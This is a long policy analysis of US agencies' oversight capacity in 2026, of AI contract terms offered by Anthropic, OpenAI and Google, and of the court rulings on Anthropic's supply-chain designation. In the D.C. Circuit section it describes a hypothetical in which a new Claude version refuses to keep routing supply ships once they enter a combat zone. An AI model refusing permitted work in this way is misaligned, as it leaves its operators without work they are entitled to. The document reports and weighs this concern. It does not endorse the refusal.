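**Weapons testing.** Congress created the test office in 1983 to advise the defence secretary on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said the office slowed the delivery of weapons by doing redundant work that the law didn't require. He estimated in a memo that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could get weapons to troops faster, but warned that the Pentagon would lose independent oversight.

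A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had less capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Some staff had more programmes than they could handle, or programmes outside their expertise. They also feared that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. A developer that shares Anthropic's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons needs to know who would test its model before troops used it.

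Civilian harm specialists check targets before a strike, for example by watching who enters and leaves a building to make sure that a supposed headquarters isn't a school. ProPublica reported that Hegseth cut their programme after polling his top commanders, all of whom opposed the cuts. He has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict troops too much.

The report by the DoD Inspector General (2026) is unusually useful to a supplier because it covers several parts of audit capacity in one programme. The department's 2022 plan on civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The department completed none of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The Army stopped paying for a database that would have recorded incidents in a standard form, and the senior committee in charge stopped meeting. Officials also refused to let the inspectors observe a meeting or open the tool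 that tracked progress. Staff told the inspectors that the tool's data was too poor to be worth reviewing, which may be true but would also be a reason for concern.

The inspector general recommended a plan to make sure the department complied with the statutes on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the department needed one. He said the centre met its legal requirement because it still had full-time staff, and that the department's policy should reflect its current leaders' priorities. The recommendation remained unresolved. Army Times (2026) reported that one member of Congress told the department it was already breaking the law.

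In February 2026 a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 160 people. The commander for the region told Congress in May that the investigation was nearly finished, but it was still going on at the end of August. The cuts could be connected, as Bowman says, but nobody has shown that they are. The Intercept also reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Without the database, auditors may struggle to check the assistant's assessments.

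On 21 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security shut its civil-rights office and froze about 600 investigations, according to ProPublica. A spokeswoman said this office and two ombudsman offices often acted as "internal adversaries" and slowed immigration enforcement (Washington Examiner's *Trump administration lays off employees from three DHS offices deemed ‘internal adversaries’*). Three advocacy groups sued. In its court filing, the Department of Homeland Security (2025) argued that the executive branch has broad discretion over its staff and priorities. It then told the court that all three offices would stay open with far fewer people.

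The court denied the groups' request for an injunction as moot in July 2025 and refused to reconsider in March 2026, according to Democracy Forward, which represents them. The department told NPR (2025) that the civil-rights office was performing "all legally required functions". But the later court records show that the office directly investigated only 3 per cent of the complaints it received, compared with about 20 per cent in the past. It also stopped accepting complaints in ten other languages and now takes them only in English, through an online portal.

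The office had weaknesses before 2025. WOLA, an advocacy group, says the office and the ombudsmen were far too small for a department of about 240,000 people and couldn't make it follow their recommendations. Restoring the old staff numbers would therefore still leave the office a weak check on the department.

### Military lawyers

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" depends on the people who tell commanders what is lawful. In the American armed forces, these are mostly uniformed lawyers called judge advocates, or JAGs. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that he fired the top lawyer of every service, but *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) says that the Navy's top lawyer had already left and that his acting replacement stayed.

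Hegseth said he didn't want the lawyers to be "roadblocks" to orders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes his fuller explanation on Fox News, that he wanted people who gave "sound constitutional advice". Any defence secretary could reasonably want that, but sound advice sometimes means objecting to an order, and a lawyer who has watched two predecessors lose their jobs may hesitate to object.

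In March 2026, Hegseth ordered a review of all the military's legal offices, with six months afterwards to make changes. He argued that the offices had grown bloated and that duplicate work kept lawyers away from commanders in the field. Current and former military lawyers told Defense One that they feared he would gut legal oversight (*Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs*, 2026). The department had meanwhile used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and federal prosecutors, and the Senate has advanced a measure to investigate this (Ioanes, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, 2026). Those assignments seem hard to reconcile with his aim of having more lawyers beside commanders.

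A supplier could ask how many lawyers advise the unit that will use its model, who can remove them, and how often in the past year they advised against an operation. The last number may be classified, but if the agency says it is zero, the supplier should ask why.

### What an outsider can learn about AI at Homeland Security

Civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. DHS listed 158 active uses in December 2024 and classed 39 of them as affecting people's safety or rights. An inventory lists each system's purpose and the part of the department that runs it, so a supplier can use it to check whether an agency already does something the supplier would forbid.

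The inventory is weaker evidence of control. In February 2024 GAO examined the two cybersecurity systems in an earlier DHS inventory and found that one wasn't AI. The department had a process for reviewing entries but didn't confirm that they were AI. For the other system, the department had fully carried out four of the eleven management practices GAO checked. An outsider would not have learned either fact from the inventory alone.

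The department's internal checks once led to changes at its agencies. After reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had run face-recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers, the civil-rights office investigated and the agency agreed to new oversight. ProPublica's *They Don't Care About Civil Rights* also reports that the details have since disappeared from the department's website, though an internet archive has a copy. A whistleblower group later reported that the office had stopped overseeing face recognition, according to Migrant Insider's *Not Our Job Anymore*. That report dates from the months after the closure, so a supplier should ask whether the 40 or so people now in the office have resumed that oversight.

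The department's inspector general, one of the two in cabinet departments whom Trump kept, says a policy from Kristi Noem's time as secretary hampered an inquiry into disaster-relief staff who skipped homes with Trump signs (Newhouse (2026), in *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*). The administration had strong political reasons to want that inquiry, because it concerned mistreatment of the president's supporters.

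A supplier can learn from public material what DHS uses AI for, which office used to check the most sensitive uses, and roughly how many people work there now, but not whether usable logs exist. It would know even less about the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which don't have to publish an inventory.

### Judging leaders by their conduct

A reviewer assessing an agency's leaders could easily end up judging their politics. It is safer to consider only conduct that bears on whether the agency will obey limits, and to decide in advance which kinds of conduct count.

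The supplier should count court orders that the agency disobeyed while they were in force, not cases it merely lost. For example, keeping the privacy board's dismissed members out broke no order once the appeal court had suspended the ruling in their favour. The supplier should count the dismissal of the inspectors general separately, among findings that officials broke a statute.

Leaders are entitled to overrule their advisers, as Hegseth did when he cut the civilian-harm programme against his commanders' advice, and there is no report that he punished them for giving it. Removing senior lawyers so that they won't become roadblocks is much stronger evidence that an agency discourages dissent, because it affects what the next lawyer will dare to say.

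Politicians exaggerate, so a public remark about legal limits should count for little unless the agency acts on it. The "internal adversaries" remark deserves weight because the department was laying off the staff it described that way.

**Past misuse.** Most large agencies have misused their powers at some point, so it is useful to ask who found the misuse, whether the agency reported it, and what happened to those responsible. The FBI's improper searches reflect badly on it, but the government's own reviewers found most of them. An agency may have no recorded misuse only because nobody is looking for it.

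Frequent changes in an agency's leadership make its assurances less dependable, since the official who gave one may be gone when the supplier needs it. But a new leader can also be an improvement, so turnover is better treated as a reason to reassess the agency than as a mark against it. Turnover can also be hard to measure. Hegseth ordered a 20 per cent cut in the number of generals in the autumn of 2026, and two months later neither his office nor the armed services would report any progress (Myers, 2026, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*).

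### Guarding against bias

A company's reviewers may well dislike a particular government, and anyone who looks for damning quotations about a minister will find some. The best protection against this bias is to choose the indicators, the period and the sources before looking at any agency, and use the same ones for every government. The agency should also see the factual findings and have a chance to correct them.

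Some of the problems in the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme predate its new leaders, so a review that covered only the period from January 2025 would wrongly blame them for everything. In March 2024, under President Biden, GAO recommended measurable goals for the programme and the department refused. The committee in charge did not name the offices responsible for each task until December 2024. The staff losses and the end of the database came after February 2025, so the newer leaders are responsible for a large part of the decline, but not for the weak tracking they inherited.

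A developer that applies the indicators symmetrically also has to accept uncomfortable results. If it would turn down a foreign ministry because that country's government had dismissed most of its internal auditors without the legally required notice, it has to explain why it supplies an American department after the US government did the same. There could be a good reason, such as courts that still work or a press that reports what officials do. The developer should put that reason in writing and give the foreign ministry the benefit of it too.

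Fixed indicators penalise openness, which is a serious flaw. Almost everything known about the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme comes from its own inspector general, GAO, officials who speak to reporters, and congressional hearings. A secretive army would produce none of this evidence and might score better. So a reviewer should record missing evidence as unknown, and for a sensitive use, an unknown should count against the customer unless the customer can supply the evidence.

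### When leaders change during a contract

In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to run the civilian-protection centre. By April 2026 Congress had not repealed the law and Hegseth had not announced a decision on the programme, but the centre had lost more than three-quarters of its staff. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025, a month after the first proposals. A supplier that watched only for changes in the law or official announcements would have missed these cuts.

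Leaders can also act openly and just as fast. DHS closed its civil-rights office in a day, and Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts with just a memo. A supplier that reviewed its customers yearly would rely on out-of-date answers for months after such decisions.

Tying reviews to events would be better. Reasonable triggers include a new minister or agency head, the removal of an inspector general or senior lawyer, an agency's refusal to give an auditor access, and the loss of, say, a quarter of an audit office's staff. The supplier would then repeat its original questions within about a month and compare the answers. Most of these events reach the press, but a contract could require the agency to report the others.

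A new leader shouldn't count as bad news in itself. Markwayne Mullin, who had replaced Noem at DHS by November 2026, could lift the policy that hampered the inspector general or rebuild the civil-rights office without asking Congress. If he did, a supplier that had restricted its service because of those problems should relax the restrictions as quickly as it imposed them.

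## Contract terms for government use of AI in 2026

A supplier can tighten or relax its limits on an agency only if the contract includes such limits. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth tried to remove them from the Pentagon's AI contracts. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

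That second instruction may matter more, because a company could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still supply a model that refuses to rank targets for an air strike. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the instruction's wording plausibly covers such refusals as well as contract terms.

The memo also makes it riskier to rely on the department's own rules. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification as possible blockers. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" because department policy restrains the military may be relying on rules that this board can waive. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, similarly argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

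Agencies don't get such broad rights automatically. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), when an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the starting point is the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. But the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transactions", a flexible type of contract outside the usual procurement rules. Neither side had default terms to rely on, so each company kept only the limits it could negotiate.

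| Term | Anthropic, as proposed | OpenAI, as published | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
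| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Not where law or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Anthropic keeps them for the two exceptions | OpenAI has "full discretion" | Google helps adjust them when the government asks |
| Intelligence agencies | Anthropic supplies them | Only under a new agreement | Not reported |

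Anthropic never signed the terms in its column. Google's contract is unpublished, and most of what is known about it comes from The Information, a technology news site.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he refused to allow two uses, which he said had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the department.

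The first was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei objected to agencies using AI to combine the records they can already buy about Americans into a picture of anyone's life. In his view, this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up. An "any lawful use" clause could not accommodate his objection because it would permit the practice.

The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defence but considered today's models too unreliable to run them. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help improve their reliability.

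The weapons exception is narrower than it sounds, because it seems to permit AI to propose targets as long as a person approves each one, even if that person has only a few seconds to decide. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through a Palantir system.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), defence officials said they wanted neither of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, but would not let a company have the final say. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the department little in practice, and the two sides were mostly arguing over who decides. EFF notes that the Pentagon reportedly offered to respect the limits "as appropriate", which would have left that decision with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic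 said the last wording it received had made "virtually no progress". Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth announced the designation, and published extracts from it on 28 February. The only surveillance they ruled out was "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After many users and employees protested, OpenAI announced two additional sentences on 2 March. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought commercially.

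The wording on bought data is the most valuable part because American law does little to restrict government use of such data. If OpenAI can enforce this wording, it got the department to give up a lawful use of AI, which the department had refused to do for Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had said that the only real limits in the first version were the law and department policy, which the department can change. In May he told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain mass domestic surveillance.

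OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons. One sentence in the published text bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. The restriction would no longer apply if the department stopped requiring human control.

OpenAI relies more on its promise to supply the model only through the cloud, since it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is probably right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a drone. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to put in a drone, so for now the cloud-only rule barely restricts the department.

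The scope of the exclusion for intelligence agencies is also unclear. OpenAI's examples are bodies "like the NSA", but combatant commands, which run military operations, have their own intelligence staff. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that an amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside those commands. OpenAI should ask whether the exclusion covers the intelligence officers its engineers would work alongside.

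The Intercept sued to get these papers. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The papers released on xAI and Google have no such section, but they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that another of the documents describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the department proposed this wording in a draft and OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The department says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, and the equivalent passage in the February amendment is blacked out. The denials may well be true, but even on OpenAI's account, the department asked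 for a model that would rarely refuse it.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI's claim that later changes in the law won't loosen its contract depends partly on the phrase "applicable law". Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national-security partnerships, said the company intended the phrase to mean the law as it stood at signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that a court would apply the law in force when the department uses the system. They cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which savings banks' agreements required them to follow "all applicable statutes" and the Supreme Court took this to include later ones. Companies that want to fix the law at a certain date normally use an express "freezing clause", and the language OpenAI published has none.

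Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that the government could bind itself to such a clause, but this part of their argument is weaker. One of their main cases concerns a couple whose free railway passes became worthless in 1906, when Congress banned free passes. That law forbade what the contract required, whereas a law that merely permitted more surveillance wouldn't prevent the department from keeping a narrower promise to OpenAI. The company could probably have negotiated a fixed standard, but the published parts of the contract don't appear to include one.

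### What the surveillance wording leaves open

Suppose army analysts buy phone-location records for a port city and ask a model to find people who behave like foreign spies. The model examines every resident's movements and flags 300 people, most of them Americans.

The department could say it was looking for foreigners and so did not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. EFF points out that officials have long described the collection of Americans' messages as incidental to foreign surveillance. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" could nullify the ban unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products. OpenAI has not published a definition. It would have a decent reply in this example, because the second sentence mentions bought data and it is hard to buy an American city's location records unintentionally.

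"Unconstrained" is even looser. If the analysts had to delete the records after five years, the department could argue that the monitoring was constrained. This looseness matters less now that the March sentences cover much of the same monitoring.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could make the ban no stricter than existing law, or it could introduce a separate ban that is compatible with the law. Tillipman finds the first reading more likely because the rest of the published text also defines its limits through legal authorities that the government interprets. But courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, and the first reading would give the words about bought data almost none. OpenAI therefore has an argument for the second reading, though a dispute could take years and the department would be using the model in the meantime.

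The ban also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". Surveillance law generally uses "U.S. persons" to mean citizens and permanent residents, so the ban might not protect a foreign student living in the United States.

### Detecting a breach and responding to it

According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on an Iranian girls' school. OpenAI should be better informed, since it runs classifiers on its own service and has staff with security clearances working with the military. It would still have trouble in the port-city case, because the analysts' request mentions only foreign spies and someone would have to notice whose records the analysts had bought.

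If OpenAI finds a breach, its stated remedy is to end the contract. Tillipman objects that termination comes after the harm and also withdraws the model from legitimate work. It might not even be possible. She cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

The parties to an other transaction agreement can agree on remedies besides termination, such as suspension, damages or a fast dispute procedure, but they have to write these into the contract because the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply. OpenAI hasn't said whether its contract includes any of them. Even a clause that only repeats the law can be useful, as Washington Technology explains, because it lets the company treat illegal use as a breach of contract. Without such a clause, OpenAI generally couldn't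 sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights.

OpenAI's safety stack is in principle the most useful protection, because it could block a forbidden request before any harm occurs. But the published terms don't settle what happens if it blocks a lawful one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was relying more on product quality than on a contractual right when he told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

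Presidential policy has since moved against this kind of supplier control. In its June memorandum, the White House told national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If OpenAI updated a classifier to block more requests, an official could call that a material change.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. According to Breaking Defense, the exception allows the NSA to use Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. A supplier that limits how its models are used can evidently keep some government customers, at least for a while, if its model is good enough.

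### Google's reported terms and its employees' objections

Google and the Pentagon reached their agreement for classified work in late April 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed to the Washington Examiner that it includes the "lawful use" language. The Information reported that the contract also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

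eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the deal's limits most fully. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should" usually expresses a hope rather than the duty that "shall" would create. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, which would allow domestic mass surveillance with enough supervision.

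Earlier in April, Google and the Department of War were discussing language that would have prevented the use of Gemini in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026). A requirement for "appropriate" oversight is easier to satisfy than that. It is unclear who asked for the change, or whether there was one, since the earlier account may have paraphrased much the same clause.

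Bullock told Nolan that Google's deal lacks even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance, and that Google would have to remove safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He also cautioned that OpenAI has published less of its contract and that the unpublished parts might undermine its assurances.

Google employees objected before and after the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that in February more than 100 wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. On 27 April more than 600 asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They rejected the idea that better contract terms could solve the problem, and the reported terms support their point that they would lack the power to stop harmful uses. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent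 two months trying to prevent the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Google replied that it still held that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It said that giving agencies access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible approach. Management also told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military.

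Google's internal review can still stop some military work. In February the company left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Reviewers can judge a drone swarm fairly easily because they know its use in advance, but they have much less information when an army wants general access to a model.

### xAI and the other suppliers

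xAI accepted "all lawful use" at about the same time as OpenAI, and Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Less is public about any limits in those contracts. Altman had predicted to his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." He had an interest in making OpenAI's terms look strict by comparison, but the department did end up with several suppliers that accepted its central demand. That leaves a developer with a weaker hand when it asks for an exception.

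### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule on 6 March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to grant an irrevocable licence to use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy from the developer.

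The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked uses such as profiling protesters, but could have kept refusals trained into the model. A company that relied on such filters, as OpenAI does, would have lost more of its safeguards than one that relied on training.

Contractors criticised the draft heavily, and on 17 June GSA published a revision without the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. The revised licence covers only the purposes of the particular contract and the commercially available features needed for them (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The revision is stricter about political bias. Contractors must "ensure" that a model is truthful and free of "ideological dogma", whereas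 the first draft required only commercial efforts. An agency could conceivably use this rule against a model that refuses politically sensitive requests.

Both versions contain data rules that could make it harder for suppliers to act on misuse. They restrict when a supplier's staff may look at government data and bar the supplier from using that data to inform its business operations or strategy. In the March draft, government data includes prompts and logs. If a developer found evidence of abuse in its logs and wanted to drop the customer, the agency could argue that the clause barred the developer from basing that decision on the logs. GSA probably had marketing and product development in mind, so a sentence allowing suppliers to investigate breaches would fix the problem.

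The comment period closed on 3 August. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope and a phased start. GSA was expected to add the clause to existing contracts in a later update. GSA does not appear to have published a final version of the clause by early December.

### What each arrangement assumes about the agency

In its terms, Anthropic assumes that the law may permit something the company finds unacceptable, but that the agency will keep a promise not to do it. Anthropic couldn't watch for violations in Claude Gov, so it depended on honest leaders and on auditors willing to report a breach. For everything outside the two exceptions, it relied on the law, much as its competitors do.

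OpenAI's arrangement depends heavily on the department's lawyers, who initially decide what "applicable law" allows. It also depends on policies that the department can rewrite. The safety stack makes OpenAI less dependent on the department's own auditors, as long as OpenAI actually controls it. Before signing, OpenAI needed to know how freely the department's lawyers could object to an operation, and Hegseth had removed some of the most senior a year earlier.

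If the reports are accurate, Google's terms require the most trust in the agency, because the department decides which human oversight is "appropriate" and can have the safety settings changed. A company could reasonably accept such terms with an agency that has strong outside oversight and well-staffed auditors. By April 2026 the Pentagon had cut its weapons-testing office roughly in half and lost most of its civilian-harm specialists, so anyone reviewing the terms carefully would have found them hard to justify for targeting work. Google hasn't said what review it carried out.

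GSA's March draft would have left most of the supervision to civilian agencies. To help them, suppliers would have had to provide tools for keeping detailed records, and a model that searched files or took several steps would have had to summarise what it did. The June version keeps the requirements for human oversight and an auditable record. But agencies don't have to read that record, so a developer should ask who will review it.

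## Whether a developer can refuse a government: the rulings of 2026

A developer can decline an agency's terms if it finds them too risky, but the Pentagon showed in 2026 that refusing can put the developer's other government business at risk. After Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions, Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that he found its product a threat to national security. Such a designation can exclude a product from government systems and from contractors' government work. By September no other American company had received one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Two federal courts have reviewed Hegseth's decision and reached opposite results.

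### From the deadline to the rehearing petition

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation online and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company.

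Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the newer one.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
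|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld 2-1, 25 September |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in late 2026 | Related appeal open in the Ninth Circuit | In force; rehearing petition pending |

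The courts differed from the start. Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the ruling quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

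The August ruling therefore did not free Anthropic from both designations. In early September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured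 the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's decision may not last.

### Lin: the government may stop buying but may not retaliate

Lin began with the undisputed point that the department can choose its own AI vendor. It was free to end the relationship lawfully and buy another model. But she held that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires.

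Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own conduct. Days before it declared Anthropic a threat, the department had considered forcing the company to supply Claude, which suggested that the military needed it. After the designation, officials kept discussing a possible collaboration on Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Lin wrote that none of this fitted "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into models on national-security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

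The government had already given up part of its position. Law & Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* reports that the government's lawyer conceded at a March hearing that Hegseth's ban on contractors had "no legal effect". Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, and the lawyer said he didn't know. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers also told her that the section 3252 designation would still let a contractor use Claude for work unrelated to the department, or use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. Contractors should be careful about relying on those assurances now, because they concerned the designation that Lin later set aside, not the one that survived.

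### The D.C. Circuit: the supplier's motive does not matter

The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the act requires no bad motive. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes them accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does".

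Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". For example, a navy planner might use Claude to route supply ships, and a new version might mistake the task for autonomous warfare and refuse to continue once the route enters a combat zone. The ships would then have no route, even though nobody at Anthropic had shut anything down. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

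That fear is reasonable, though the department had some protection because it had to approve each new version of Claude before it went onto a classified network. Officials could test each version and keep the old one if the new one refused too much. But testing might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, and the old version would gradually become outdated.

The majority's harder problem is that every developer shapes its models through training. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin used the same phrase to make the opposite point, that Claude was no worse than its competitors. OpenAI arguably has more day-to-day control over what the military can do, because it runs its own classifiers on the service. The main difference was that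 Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson argued similarly in dissent that verbs such as "sabotage" show Congress meant subversive acts carried out through deception, and that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

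Henderson's reading seems the better one. A mapping company whose licence forbids missile guidance "declines to grant" a function, and few people would call that a supply-chain attack. But the majority's reading has some basis in the text, because the 2018 act covers "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate" to its list. The Katsas opinion had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the two rulings' interpretations of the statutes are compatible.

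The rulings conflict much more directly on why the department acted. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's announcement, which Anthropic (2026) reproduced in its petition to the D.C. Circuit, contains evidence for both courts' findings. In it, he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and also demanded access for every lawful purpose. If the D.C. Circuit's approach prevails, retaliation will be hard to prove in cases like this one, because a developer that criticises an agency's governance will usually have refused some term as well.

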